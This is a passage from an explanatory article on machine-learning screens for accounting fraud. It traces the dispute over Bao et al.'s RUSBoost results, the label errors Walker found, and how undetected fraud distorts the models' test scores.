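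The two-year gap between training and testing is based on research by Alexander Dyck and colleagues, who found that a fraud takes about 24 months on average to become public. The textbook chapter *Prediction*, which reworks the study's data, reports a median delay of 3.7 years between the end of the last fiscal year an SEC release covers and the release itself. An analyst scoring fiscal 2001 accounts in September 2002 would not yet have seen the releases for 90 percent of the fraud firm-years from 2000, or for 51 percent of those from 1997. The analyst might have learned of some of these frauds from the companies' own corrections, but the model's labels come from the releases.

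The chapter's remedy is to mark a firm-year as fraud only if the SEC had issued the release by the date of the test. This removes the hindsight, but it leaves many frauds from the last few years of training data labeled as non-fraud. The chapter suggests that adding those years could make a model worse.

Serial fraud, which covers several consecutive years, creates another problem. Delphi, the car-parts maker in the earlier example, misstated its accounts from 2000 to 2004. A model trained on Delphi's 2000 and 2001 accounts, labeled as fraud, might give the company a high score in 2003 simply because its size and number of shares had changed little. The score would then reflect Delphi's identity rather than signs of fraud. To prevent this, the study relabels those training years as clean whenever a fraud continues into the test year. The authors' dispute with Walker centers on how consistently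 they applied this rule.

Bao and colleagues chose the 1 percent cutoff, or about 60 companies a year, because the SEC's cases typically cover less than 1 percent of companies. Besides the AUC, they use normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines. It gives a fraud at rank i a credit of 1/log₂(i + 1), gives no credit for frauds below the cutoff, and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. Suppose there are two frauds, at ranks 1 and 3. Their credits add up to 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, while a perfect ranking would put them at ranks 1 and 2 for a total of 1 + 0.63 = 1.63, so the NDCG is 0.92. Counting only the flagged companies suits an agency that can investigate only a limited number, although the extra credit for first place matters little if staff will examine all 60 companies anyway.

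### Other ways to handle rare cases and more data

Undersampling is one of several responses to the rarity of fraud. In an earlier conference paper, *Detecting Accounting Frauds in Publicly Traded U.S. Firms*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2016) kept all the data and tried SVMs with a larger penalty for missing a fraud than for flagging a clean company. The right penalty depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed fraud does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, any company whose chance of fraud exceeds 1 in 21 is worth flagging.

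*Financial Statement Fraud Detection* (Perols, 2011) compared six kinds of model while varying the ratio of fraudulent to clean companies and the relative cost of missing a fraud versus flagging a clean company. Logistic regression and support vector machines did well, which Perols called somewhat surprising given the more elaborate methods available.

Perols and three co-authors later proposed a more systematic kind of undersampling in *Finding Needles in a Haystack* (2017). Their method divides the clean cases into several subsets and combines each with all the known frauds. It trains a separate model on each combination and averages the predictions, so the result depends less on any one sample of clean cases. Each model also receives only some of the variables, because a few dozen frauds are too few to give reliable estimates for a hundred or more variables at once. RUSBoost also uses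 many samples, but it trains its trees in sequence, each correcting the ones before, whereas these models are trained independently.

In *Using machine learning to detect misstatements* (2020), Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues added information about share prices, corporate governance and auditors to accounting figures. They trained their model to find material misstatements that companies later corrected, which are more common than AAERs. In their tests, the Perols sampling method did no better than random undersampling. They suggested that careful sampling helps less when there are more cases to learn from.

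Their main model uses gradient-boosted trees. Like RUSBoost, it builds small trees one after another, but each new tree predicts the error that remains in the current estimate. For company i, the error is rᵢ = yᵢ − pᵢ, where yᵢ is 1 for a misstatement and 0 otherwise, and pᵢ is the model's current probability. The model keeps a running score F, which it converts into a probability with p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), and updates it after each tree:

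Fₘ(x) = Fₘ₋₁(x) + ν·hₘ(x)

Here hₘ is the new tree's output and ν is a small number that stops any one tree from changing the score too much.

The model would start by giving each of the ten companies a 20 percent probability of fraud, since two of the ten are frauds. The error is +0.8 for the two frauds, A and B, and −0.2 for the others. Suppose the first tree splits the companies at $25 million of cash. A, B, C and E have an average error of +0.3, so their scores should rise, and the scores of the other six should fall. With ν at 0.1, the usual formula moves the four to about 23 percent and the six to about 18 percent. The next tree is fitted to the remaining errors, and after several hundred such steps the probabilities can reflect complicated combinations of variables.

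Bertomeu and colleagues' main finding about the inputs was that accounting variables did not detect misstatements well on their own but became important in combination with audit and market variables. Decision trees can find such combinations automatically, whereas SEC staff using the CIRA dashboard have to notice them themselves.

### What the model can tell an investigator

A common way to find which variables matter is to measure how much each one helps the trees separate fraud cases from clean ones. A group of cases is most mixed when half are fraud and half are clean, and pure when all are of one kind. A variable's importance is the reduction in mixing from splits on that variable, averaged over all the trees. In the worked example, the split on cash separated its sample perfectly and the split on receivables did not, so cash would rank higher.

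The 2015 draft reports this ranking for its 24 items, averaged over the test years 2003 to 2005:

| Rank | Item |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cash and short-term investments |
| 2 | Total assets |
| 3 | Number of common shares |
| 4 | Share price at the end of the fiscal year |
| 5 | Property, plant and equipment |
| 6 | Depreciation and amortization |
| 7 | Inventories |
| 8 | Cost of goods sold |
| 9 | Receivables |
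| 10 | Debt due within a year |

Bao and colleagues compared the list with the accounts that companies had misstated according to the SEC's releases. The two overlapped a good deal, which they took as a sign that the model was using the right figures. Revenue, the figure companies misstated most often, ranked only 17th, but the researchers pointed out that receivables, which are closely related to revenue, ranked ninth. They suspected that the share figures were useful because misstating companies often issue new stock, and because the share price reflects trading by people who know or guess what is happening. They left both ideas for others to test.

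Company size may be a simpler explanation for part of the ranking. Total assets, the number of shares, and property, plant and equipment all measure size, so the model may have learned partly which sizes of company the SEC tends to bring cases against. The ranking also doesn't show whether high or low values of a variable raise the score, even for cash, which ranks first. Rankings can be unstable too. Bertomeu and colleagues warn that when several variables carry similar information, the algorithm may rank one above another mainly because of the fitting procedure.

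An investigator needs to know why the model flagged a company. This is simple to work out in a logistic regression, where each ratio contributes its weight times its value to the total. For an ensemble, analysts can estimate contributions with Shapley values, a method from game theory that assigns each input a share of the difference between the company's score and the average score. An input's share is the average change in the prediction when its value becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could be revealed.

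In the toy model, the average score is 31.7 percent and B's is 58.4 percent. B's low cash adds 35.0 points, because it earned B a vote that most companies did not get, and its modest receivables subtract 8.3. The investigator would learn that the model flagged B because it had little cash. That explanation describes the arithmetic correctly but is a poor lead, since having little cash is not a misstatement. C, whose accounts are clean, would get the same explanation.

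Apart from any difference in accuracy, ratios are easier than raw numbers to turn into questions for a company. If a model flags a company because its receivables grew 50 percent faster than sales, a reviewer can write to the company and ask why. An unusual combination of total assets, share count and depreciation is much harder to turn into a question that an accountant could answer. Bertomeu and colleagues took an approach between the two, using a program called inTrees to extract short rules from their ensemble. Each rule is a list of conditions that identifies a group of companies at higher risk. An invented example would be "soft assets above 70 percent, and a new auditor". An investigator can use such a rule to see what a flagged company has in common with past cases, but not which of its figures might be wrong.

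*Predicting material misstatements using machine learning*, a more recent paper by Parker, Jiang and colleagues, also combines raw figures with other data, in this case audit variables and qualitative information. It updates the model as new information arrives and uses explanation methods to identify the inputs that matter most.

### Networks of linked companies

All these models score a company from its own record, but a fraud may need a second company. For example, a company can inflate its revenue by selling to a business that one of its directors controls, and each set of accounts may look ordinary on its own. In *Corporate Fraud Detection in Rich-yet-Noisy Financial Graph*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a model that also uses links between companies. Their data cover companies on the Shanghai and Shenzhen exchanges from 2003 to 2020, with 429 financial measures for each of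 about 45,000 firm-years. Two different companies are linked if they share a director, supervisor or executive, or if they have done business as related parties, meaning that they already had a connection or common interests.

The model is a graph neural network. It represents each company as a list of numbers and repeatedly mixes that list with those of the companies linked to it:

hᵢ′ = σ(W·Σⱼ aᵢⱼhⱼ)

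Here hⱼ is the list of numbers for company j, aᵢⱼ is the strength of its link to company i, W is a table of weights that the model learns, and σ is a simple non-linear function. After one round, a company's numbers reflect its direct partners, and after two, they also reflect its partners' partners. A company with unremarkable accounts can then get a high score because it trades with several suspicious companies.

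On the main board, the people and transactions in the network outnumber the firm-years by 28 to 1, and when all of them are included, most of what the model mixes in is noise. Wang and colleagues therefore first learn a list of numbers for every company, person and transaction, so that linked ones have similar lists. This condenses the information about people and transactions into the companies' lists. They then remove the people and transactions and connect companies directly, giving more weight to pairs with more links between them.

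They also address the problem that company C illustrated. Only 30 percent of the frauds in their data came to light in the year they happened, so many clean labels were wrong at the time. Their training method estimates the chance that a true fraud has a clean label, which can vary with the company and its neighbors. Suppose the model gives a company a 40 percent chance of fraud and estimates that regulators catch 60 percent of such frauds. The chance of a fraud label is then 24 percent, and training compares the actual label with that figure. A clean label therefore lowers the model's fraud estimate less than it would without the correction. The method corrects only clean labels, because regulators miss many frauds but seldom accuse an innocent company. It still relies on an estimate of how much fraud regulators miss, which nobody can observe directly.

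A US regulator could not simply adopt this design. Between a tenth and a sixth of the Chinese firm-years are labeled as fraud, compared with 0.7 percent in the American data, partly because the Chinese labels also cover other violations such as insider trading. The network also links each company's records across years, so a known fraud in one year can raise the company's score in the next. This would help a regulator follow up old cases, but it makes it harder to tell whether the model can find new ones.

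## How accurate are the models once testing errors are removed?

When Bao and colleagues published their RUSBoost model in 2020, they reported that it beat two older methods "by a large margin". They gave these averages for the test years 2003 to 2008 on the CLS Blue Sky Blog:

| Model | Inputs | AUC | NDCG, top 1 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| RUSBoost | 28 raw items | 0.725 | 0.049 |
| Logistic regression | 14 ratios | 0.672 | 0.028 |
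| Support vector machine with financial kernel | 28 raw items | 0.626 | 0.020 |

Over the six years, RUSBoost placed 16 recorded fraud cases in the top 1 percent of its rankings, compared with 9 for the logistic regression. In 2021 Stephen Walker found that most of that lead came from the way the dataset identified frauds. After the correction, RUSBoost still had the higher AUC, but it did about as well as the logistic regression among the top-ranked companies, the ones a regulator would examine.

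The older model is based on the F-score, a seven-variable regression that Dechow and colleagues published in 2011. Bao and colleagues chose the F-score as their benchmark because accounting researchers generally considered it the most comprehensive fraud model, but they built a similar regression with 14 ratios.

NDCG gives a model more credit for ranking frauds near the top of its list. Suppose a year has 40 recorded frauds and the list has 60 places. A perfect ranking would fill the first 40 places with frauds and receive a total credit of about 11.1. One fraud at rank 30 adds 0.20, which divided by 11.1 gives an NDCG of 0.018, so two or three such frauds a year would produce the published 0.049. A single fraud at rank 1 would give 0.09. With so few frauds on the list, the position of one or two companies can determine which model scores higher.

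### One fraud with two identifiers

The study relabeled the training years of serial frauds as clean by matching identifiers. Its program listed the identifier of every fraud in the test year, looked for the same identifiers in the training data, and changed those labels from 1 (fraud) to 0 (clean).

The identifiers were the SEC's release numbers with a digit that the authors had added to the end. Walker found that this digit was 1 for all but 17 of the 413 cases. In those 17, the identifier ended in 1 for the earlier years of the fraud and 2 for the later years, so the program treated each fraud as two.

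Delphi, the car-parts maker, was one of the 17. The SEC's release, number 2504, covered 2000 to 2004, but the dataset had no row for 2002 because Compustat lacked a figure for the long-term debt Delphi issued that year. In the test for 2003, this happened:

| Fiscal year | Identifier | Use in the 2003 test | Label under the study's rule | Label the model received |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 25041 | Training | Clean | Fraud |
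| 2001 | 25041 | Training | Clean | Fraud |
| 2002 | No row | None | None | None |
| 2003 | 25042 | Test | Hidden from the model | Hidden from the model |

The program searched the training data for the identifier 25042, found nothing, and left Delphi's 2000 and 2001 accounts labeled as fraud. RUSBoost could then learn Delphi's characteristics from those accounts and use them to identify the company two years later. Walker reports that if Delphi had had a single identifier, the model would not have caught it in either 2003 or 2004.

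The 17 cases made up 4 percent of the total but accounted for 10 of the 16 hits. When Walker asked about the extra digit, Bin Ke replied for the authors that it separated years of a fraud that were not consecutive in their sample. Walker objected that a fraud is still the same fraud when the database is missing a year in the middle. He also pointed out that the authors could have kept some of the missing rows, because they had filled in zeros for four other items when Compustat had no figure.

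Walker then put the SEC's original numbers back, changed nothing else, and ran the authors' program again. These are the recorded cases in the top 1 percent:

| Run | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 | 2007 | 2008 | Total | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 | 4.5% |
| Walker's rerun, data unchanged | 7 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 | 4.2% |
| Original identifiers restored | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 | 2.5% |

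Walker could not explain why his first rerun found 15 cases instead of 16. The more important comparison is with the ratio-based regression, which had a published precision of 2.63 percent. Walker concluded that this older model was better, but it is fairer to call the result a tie. Each model caught nine cases, and the gap in precision amounts to less than half a company out of the roughly 357 that each flagged.

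### The reply, the erratum and the journal's inquiry

Bao, Ke and colleagues (2021) defended their results in *A Response to “Critique of an Article on Machine Learning”*, published in the same issue of *Econ Journal Watch* as the critique. They said they had found no evidence that missing values or serial fraud changed their conclusions. They argued that Walker should have chosen the number of trees again after changing the labels. When they did this, RUSBoost caught 10 cases.

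Walker (2021), in *Rejoinder to the Critique of an Article on Machine Learning*, replied that 10 was very close to his 9 and far from 16. The ratio model also scored higher on NDCG in the authors' new figures, 0.0273 to 0.0237. They had criticized him for ignoring their alternative test periods, but he noted that extending the test to 2014 added three cases to each model's total.

The reply also argued that if a fraud comes to light before the test year, an analyst at the time would know that the earlier accounts were false, so relabeling them as clean would discard real information. Gow (2022), in *Should Bao et al. (2020) be retracted?*, saw no reason why a missing Compustat figure should coincide with a fraud coming to light. Gow also found that the SEC never issued a release before the end of the last period the release covered, so an analyst could not have had a confirmed label for any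 fraud still running in the test year.

In 2022 the authors published an erratum in the *Journal of Accounting Research*, where the original study had appeared. They said that an error in their program had left about 10 percent of the frauds that spanned both periods with their fraud labels in the training data. The correction changed the main results as follows:

| | RUSBoost, 2020 | Ratio model, 2020 | RUSBoost, erratum | Ratio model, erratum |
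|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.725 | 0.672 | 0.7228 | About 0.671 |
| NDCG, top 1 percent | 0.049 | 0.028 | 0.0237 | 0.0273 |
| Recorded cases caught | 16 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

RUSBoost now caught two more cases than the other model but had a lower NDCG. This can happen if the other model ranked the cases it caught higher on its lists, or if those cases fell in years with fewer cases to find.

In the erratum, Bao and colleagues emphasized the years 2003 to 2005, when RUSBoost still led on NDCG, and said they had considered this the cleanest test period in their 2020 study. Gow called that "simply an impossible reading" of a study whose main results all covered 2003 to 2008. The 2015 draft did use the shorter period, because its data included releases only up to September 2010. Releases took about five years on average to appear, so many later frauds would still have been missing. That reason had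 weakened by 2020, because Bao and colleagues had added releases up to the end of 2018. The choice of period matters a great deal because eight of the nine hits in Walker's corrected rerun came from 2003 to 2005.

Walker (2022), in *Erroneous Erratum to Accounting Fraud Article*, replied that the program had worked as written and that the fault was in the dataset. He asked the journal to investigate possible research misconduct. Gow reports that, by Walker's count, RUSBoost caught only 8 cases, the same as the ratio model. The published model used 3,000 trees, but Walker said the authors' procedure for choosing the number selected 1,000, and Gow's own search selected 900. Gow worried that the authors had settled on a transparent procedure only after seeing the corrected results.

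Gow thought the journal should retract the article and publish a corrected version, which does not require a finding of misconduct. The correction had overturned the main result, and a reader of both the article and the erratum could still miss this. Gow also reproduced the identifiers in about 14 lines of code, matching all but one of the 17 cases, and had difficulty seeing how the authors could have created them by accident. But Gow suspected that problems of this kind are common in accounting research. This one was discovered because the journal required the authors to share their data and code.

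The journal closed its inquiry in June 2023 without finding misconduct. *Journal of Accounting Research's Report on Its Own Research-Misconduct Investigation* (Klein, 2023) quotes reviewers who judged that misconduct had not been definitively established, and reports that the senior editors agreed. Klein, who edits *Econ Journal Watch* and so was not a neutral observer, complained that the accounting journal's unpublished report did not examine how the two identifiers came about, but said explicitly that this was a criticism of the journal and not an accusation against the authors. The authors now state on their data page that they use the SEC's original numbers to handle serial fraud.

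### What a regulator would get from the corrected model

Correcting the errors barely changed RUSBoost's advantage in AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random fraud case above a random clean one. RUSBoost's AUC is about 0.72, and the ratio model's is about 0.67. *Prediction* reports that the erratum also gives an AUC of 0.684 for a logistic regression on all the raw items. If that is right, about 0.01 of the 0.05 advantage comes from switching from ratios to raw items, and the other 0.04 comes from switching from a regression to an ensemble of trees.

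Once testing errors are removed, neither model has a meaningful lead at the top of the list. A difference of ten cases to eight over six years is too small to justify choosing one model over the other, and it disappears in Walker's count. A model can still have a higher AUC without leading at the top, because the AUC also counts improvements far below the top 1 percent.

By the erratum's count, one or two of the 60 or so companies that RUSBoost flags each year are recorded fraud cases. This slightly overstates the number of separate frauds, because each hit is one company in one year and the same fraud can count twice, as Delphi's did in the published results.

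Random selection is the natural comparison, but it depends on how common recorded fraud was in the test years. The rate over the whole dataset, 1991 to 2014, was 0.7 percent. Walker (2021), in *Machine Learning and Corporate Fraud Detection*, his doctoral dissertation, found the same rate for 2003 to 2012 in a somewhat different sample, with far fewer cases toward the end of the period. The rate for 2003 to 2008 was therefore probably higher than 0.7 percent. Here is what 357 companies would yield under two assumptions:

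| Share of firm-years with a recorded case | Cases in a random 357 | RUSBoost's 10 cases compared with chance | Share of all recorded cases that RUSBoost caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7% | 2.5 | 4.0 times | 4.0% |
| 1.0% | 3.6 | 2.8 times | 2.8% |

The model's ranking is informative, but a list this short misses about 96 or 97 percent of the recorded cases. A perfect ranking would have put nearly all of them on the list.

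Reviewing 60 companies would occupy only five or six of the almost 300 staff in the SEC's disclosure review programme for a year, at their average of about eleven reviews each. Finding one recorded case would take about 36 reviews, or roughly three years of one person's work, compared with nine to thirteen years if staff chose companies at random. These figures assume that a review always uncovers the fraud, but a letter asking for clearer disclosure often would not. They also assume that staff spend all their time on annual reviews, although they have other duties.

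### Removing more of the hindsight

Restoring the identifiers fixed only one source of hindsight. The study's two-year gap between training and test data still lets the model learn from frauds that the SEC had not yet announced. For his dissertation, Walker collected the dates of releases issued after 1999 and found that they came out four years after the fiscal year concerned, on both the mean and the median. He therefore ran the authors' program with longer gaps:

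| Gap and identifiers | Cases in the top 1 percent, 2003–2008 | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, as published | 16 | 4.5% |
| Three years, as published | 13 | 3.7% |
| Four years, as published | 8 | 2.3% |
| Four years, originals restored | 4 | 1.1% |

Four cases are barely more than a random draw would produce. Walker took this as further evidence that the older model was better, but the comparison is not quite fair because the ratio model's nine cases came from a test with a two-year gap. A longer gap also removes recent frauds from the training data, including some that an analyst would have known about.

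*Prediction*, the textbook chapter Gow was preparing when writing the case for retraction, follows a stricter rule, under which a model can learn only from releases that the SEC has already issued. The chapter's authors rebuilt the test from the raw Compustat figures, with new settings for RUSBoost, and compared it with AdaBoost and a logistic regression on the same 28 items:

| Model | AUC, average for 2003–2008 | NDCG, top 1 percent | NDCG, top 3 percent |
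|---|---|---|---|
| RUSBoost | 0.705 | 0.029 | 0.045 |
| AdaBoost | 0.666 | 0.011 | 0.038 |
| Logistic regression on raw items | 0.646 | 0.010 | 0.031 |

This is good evidence that RUSBoost ranks companies better than a regression given the same raw figures, even without hindsight. It also suggests that undersampling helps, since that is the main difference between RUSBoost and AdaBoost. But the chapter did not test a regression on ratios, which matched RUSBoost in the erratum, so it doesn't show whether RUSBoost would beat that model.

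Results varied widely from year to year, which the averages don't show. In 2007 RUSBoost placed none of the recorded cases in the top 3 percent of companies, and its AUC fell to 0.662. In 2008 the logistic regression had a higher NDCG in the top 1 percent than RUSBoost, 0.060 against 0.038. An agency that adopted RUSBoost after a good year could easily have been disappointed by its results the following year.

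### Nine models over twenty years

Walker also compared nine models on every year from 1993 to 2012, a much longer test than usual. He left out financial companies and shares priced below $5, which reduced the list to about 38 companies a year at the 1 percent cutoff. Every model that needed retraining had a four-year gap. The table gives the recorded cases that eight of the models caught:

| Model | Top 1 percent, 1993–2002 | Top 1 percent, 2003–2012 | Top 1 percent, all years | Top 10 percent, all years |
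|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost on a large set of ratios and other variables | 17 | 10 | 27 | 190 |
| F-score with its original weights | 21 | 6 | 27 | 180 |
| F-score variables, weights re-estimated each year | 21 | 5 | 26 | 162 |
| XGBoost on 28 raw items | 17 | 3 | 20 | 143 |
| M-score | 13 | 5 | 18 | 123 |
| RUSBoost on 28 raw items | 16 | 0 | 16 | 184 |
| Four-year sales growth | 13 | 1 | 14 | 175 |
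| Benford score | 7 | 3 | 10 | 90 |

XGBoost is a popular program for building gradient-boosted trees. The M-score is a regression that Messod Beneish published in 1999. The Benford score measures how far the first digits of a company's figures depart from Benford's law, under which about 30 percent of the numbers in many natural datasets begin with 1. The ninth model added the Benford score to the re-estimated F-score and caught 25 cases in the top 1 percent, one fewer than the F-score variables caught alone.

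The best machine-learning model and the F-score each caught 27 cases among 773 flagged firm-years, a precision of 3.5 percent. About 1.1 percent of the firm-years in the test had a recorded case, so flagging the same number at random would have caught about eight or nine. The F-score had some advantage because Dechow and her colleagues had estimated its weights on data from much of the same period. The version that Walker re-estimated each year, without this advantage, caught 26, so the overlap probably explains little of the result.

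In the second decade, XGBoost caught ten cases and the F-score caught six. That may be a real improvement, but the difference is only four cases in ten years. In Walker's test, no model did statistically significantly better than the F-score in the top 1 percent, using the usual 5 percent threshold.

The results also count against the idea that raw figures are better than ratios. XGBoost caught 27 cases with ratios and 20 with raw items. But the set of ratios was much larger, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the format. RUSBoost on raw items did badly at the top of the list in the second decade, yet over all twenty years it came second to XGBoost on ratios at the 10 percent cutoff. It ranked many frauds fairly high but few very high, which fits its good AUC in the other tests.

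Ranking companies by their sales growth over four years did surprisingly well, although it required no training. At the wider cutoff of 10 percent, it caught 175 of the 825 recorded cases in the test, while XGBoost caught 190. That cutoff flags about 380 companies a year. Only 2.5 percent of XGBoost's flags were recorded cases, and the model still missed more than three-quarters of the cases.

Models with similar totals also flag different companies. Of the 773 firm-years that XGBoost put in its top 1 percent, the F-score flagged only 73. A third method, sales growth, flagged only six of those 73, and none of the six had a recorded case. Whether a company appears on a list of suspects therefore depends heavily on which model the regulator chose, even when the models are equally accurate overall.

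### Why some tests give flattering scores

Many earlier studies reported much higher success rates, partly because they tested models on samples with far more fraud than a regulator would meet. Walker uses Bayes' rule to show the effect:

precision = (base rate × recall) / (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false positive rate)

The false positive rate is the share of clean companies that the model flags. At the 10 percent cutoff, XGBoost flagged 23 percent of the recorded cases and 9.9 percent of the other firm-years. In a test with equal numbers of each, its precision would be 0.23/(0.23 + 0.099), or 70 percent. On the real population, its precision was 2.5 percent. The difference comes entirely from the mix of companies in the test.

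Even a far better model would flag mostly clean companies when recorded fraud is rare. Walker considers a model that catches 95 percent of frauds and flags only 5 percent of clean companies, which would imply an AUC of about 0.95. Its precision would be 95 percent in a balanced sample but 8.7 percent if only one company in 200 were a recorded case.

The AUC compares one fraud with one clean company at a time, so it does not depend on the proportion of frauds, but it can depend on which clean companies are included. Cecchini and colleagues tested their support vector machine on matched companies and found it beat the older regression. When Bao and colleagues ran a version of it on every company, its AUC was 0.626, below the regression's 0.672. Their study differed in other ways too, so matching may not explain the whole reversal. Training on a balanced sample, as RUSBoost does, does not cause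 this problem if the test uses the full population.

Splitting firm-years at random can also inflate a model's test score. Suppose a researcher puts 70 percent of firm-years in the training set and the rest in the test set. If one year of a two-year fraud is in the test set, there is a 70 percent chance that the model trained on the other year. For a four-year fraud, there is a 97 percent chance that it trained on at least one of the other three years. A flexible model can then score well by recognizing companies, as RUSBoost did with Delphi. A random split also allows a model to be trained on data from 2007 and tested on data from 2003.

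*Prediction* illustrates the problem with Enron, whose chief financial officer from 1998 to 2000 was Andrew Fastow. If the data included executives' initials, a model trained on 1998 and 1999 could learn that "AF" means fraud. It would correctly flag Enron in 2000 without having learned anything useful about other companies. The chapter's remedy is to keep all of a company's years on the same side of the split when choosing a model's settings, and to use later years for the final test.

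Testing a model on its own training data is worse still. With a cutoff of 50 percent probability, the chapter's logistic regression flagged one firm-year in its training data, which was a fraud. When it scored companies left out of training, it flagged 17 firm-years, all false alarms, and missed all 209 known frauds. A 50 percent cutoff works poorly for rare events, which is one reason to rank companies instead, but the drop in precision from 100 percent to zero came entirely from the change of test data.

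### What an error costs depends on who makes it

An online shop that screens payments can set its cutoff by comparing the cost of shipping goods to a thief with the cost of turning away an honest customer. Walker notes that Beneish weighed the two kinds of error similarly for the M-score in 1999. Fraud investigators have a harder problem, because each new investigation takes people away from existing ones. At the corrected model's rate, a regulator would examine about 35 companies without a recorded case for every company with one. That may be acceptable for a review that ends in a letter, but fully investigating every company on the list would be very expensive.

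Some people who look for fraud for a living avoid these models for this reason. Carson Block of Muddy Waters Research, a firm that bets against companies it suspects, said that with screens "you get a lot of false positives". Howard Schilit, who wrote a popular book on accounting tricks, told Walker that he did not use advanced statistical models.

Timing also matters more to an investor than to a regulator, who can act on a correct warning at once. *Prediction* gives the example of Matt Earl, a short seller who announced in November 2015 that he was betting against Wirecard, a German payments company, when its shares cost €46.50. He was right that its accounts were fraudulent, but he had given up his position by April 2018, probably at a large loss. The shares reached €227.72 that August, and regulators took no action over the fraud until June 2020. An investor needs to know roughly when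 a fraud will come out, but the models in these tests estimate only whether a company's accounts resemble those in past SEC cases.

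## Do the models learn fraud, or only the fraud that regulators catch?

A fraud becomes a recorded case only if a company commits it, someone discovers it and the SEC decides to bring an action. The share of companies with a recorded case is therefore a product:

P(recorded) = P(committed) × P(detected, if committed) × P(pursued, if detected)

A model trained on AAERs has data only on the left-hand side. It learns to give high scores to companies for which the whole product is large, whether they misstate often, are easy to catch or make attractive targets for the SEC. Here is an invented example:

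| | Large companies | Small companies |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | 3% | 6% |
| Detected, if committed | 50% | 25% |
| Pursued, if detected | 60% | 20% |
| Recorded | 0.9% | 0.3% |

A model that learned the recorded rates perfectly would score the large companies three times as high as the small ones, even though the small ones are twice as likely to misstate.

Figures in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) suggest that company size affects the labels. They cover misconduct that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. Excluding clerical errors, 6.1 percent of companies with more than $750 million in assets had a restatement, compared with 5.2 percent of smaller ones. The gap was wider for AAERs, which covered 2.1 percent of the large companies and 0.5 percent of the small ones. Large companies may have committed worse misstatements,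 which would explain part of the gap. The SEC may also prefer to spend a limited budget on cases that affect many investors, which would help explain why total assets and the number of shares ranked so high among RUSBoost's inputs.

### What undetected fraud does to a test score

Suppose that 3 percent of 1,000 companies misstate their accounts and regulators catch a third of them. That makes 30 misstating companies, of which 10 have a recorded case. Compare a perfect screen with one that can recognize only the frauds that regulators catch:

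| | Flags all 30 misstating companies | Flags only the 10 that regulators caught |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Measured precision | 33% | 100% |
| Measured recall | 100% | 100% |
| True precision | 100% | 100% |
| True recall | 100% | 33% |

The test counts 20 of the perfect screen's correct flags as false positives, so a researcher would choose the other screen, which misses two-thirds of the frauds.

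Real screens may also be more precise than they look. The corrected RUSBoost model flagged about 357 firm-years, and 10 of them were recorded fraud cases, a precision of 2.8 percent. If regulators had caught only a third of the frauds on the list, it would have contained about 30, or 8.4 percent. The model's advantage over random selection would not change, because a random list would also contain three times as many frauds as recorded cases. A model that has learned which frauds are easy to catch will list fewer uncaught frauds than this calculation assumes.

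Blind spots are harder to correct for. If regulators have never caught a certain kind of fraud, every company that commits it is labeled clean in both the training data and the test data. Low fraud scores for those companies then count as correct, so neither AUC nor precision would reveal the problem.

### How much fraud goes undetected?

About 4 percent of companies on the two main US exchanges restate their earnings each year. Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, points out that this could mean that every company misstates and 4 percent get caught, or that 4 percent misstate and all of them get caught. To tell the difference, researchers need a case where detection changed but the amount of fraud did not.

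Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to study fraud that normally goes undetected. Andersen audited about a fifth of large US listed companies until it failed in 2002, after the Enron scandal. Its clients had to find new auditors, who had strong reasons to look for anything Andersen had missed, and journalists and short sellers were looking too. The study compares 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting only frauds that had begun by the end of November 2001. Almost nobody had expected the collapse, so it could not have influenced managers' decisions to commit those frauds.

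The calculation assumes that fraud had been equally common in the two groups, and that all of it came out at the former Andersen clients. In that case:

share normally caught = exposure rate at other companies / exposure rate at former Andersen clients

The study reports the total number of cases and this ratio for four measures of misconduct, which together imply the following counts:

| Measure | Exposed at former Andersen clients | Exposed at other companies | Share normally caught |
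|---|---|---|---|
| Securities fraud that an auditor detected | 7 (2.0%) | 14 (0.6%) | 29% |
| Restatements, excluding clerical errors | 51 (14.4%) | 117 (4.9%) | 34% |
| Securities class actions | 15 (4.2%) | 48 (2.0%) | 47% |
| AAERs | 13 (3.7%) | 46 (1.9%) | 52% |

The authors' best estimate is that 33 percent of fraud comes to light in normal times (95 percent confidence interval: 24 to 45 percent). This estimate combines the first two rows, because a new auditor is most likely to find those kinds of misconduct. The authors divide the observed rates by this figure to estimate that, in an average year, 10 percent of large companies commit securities fraud and 41 percent misreport in some way that goes beyond clerical error.

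The evidence supports the first assumption fairly well. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients looked no worse than other companies on eight measures of fraud, including the M-score and the F-score. This check is partly circular, since those measures either count frauds that were caught or come from models built on them. More convincingly, AAERs and restatements were about equally common in the two groups from 2004 to 2006, when the extra attention should have faded.

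The second assumption is almost certainly false, because even intense scrutiny misses some fraud. The scandals probably also made the other companies' auditors more careful. Both errors make the estimate too high, so the true share caught in normal times would be below a third.

A more serious objection concerns what the study counts as fraud. Restatements make up 168 of the 189 events behind the best estimate, and a new auditor may demand one just because it reads an accounting rule differently from the old auditor. Joseph Grundfest, a Stanford law professor and former SEC commissioner, complained that the study's frauds include "honest mistakes and differences of opinion about accounting treatment", according to CFO Brew (2023). Dyck replied that the events matter to investors either way. Zingales told Ivanova (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and Elizabeth Holmes may just be the tip...*, that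 only a court can document intent, and most cases settle before a verdict. This is a fair defense of the method, but it means the 33 percent is better read as an estimate of serious misreporting than of deliberate fraud.

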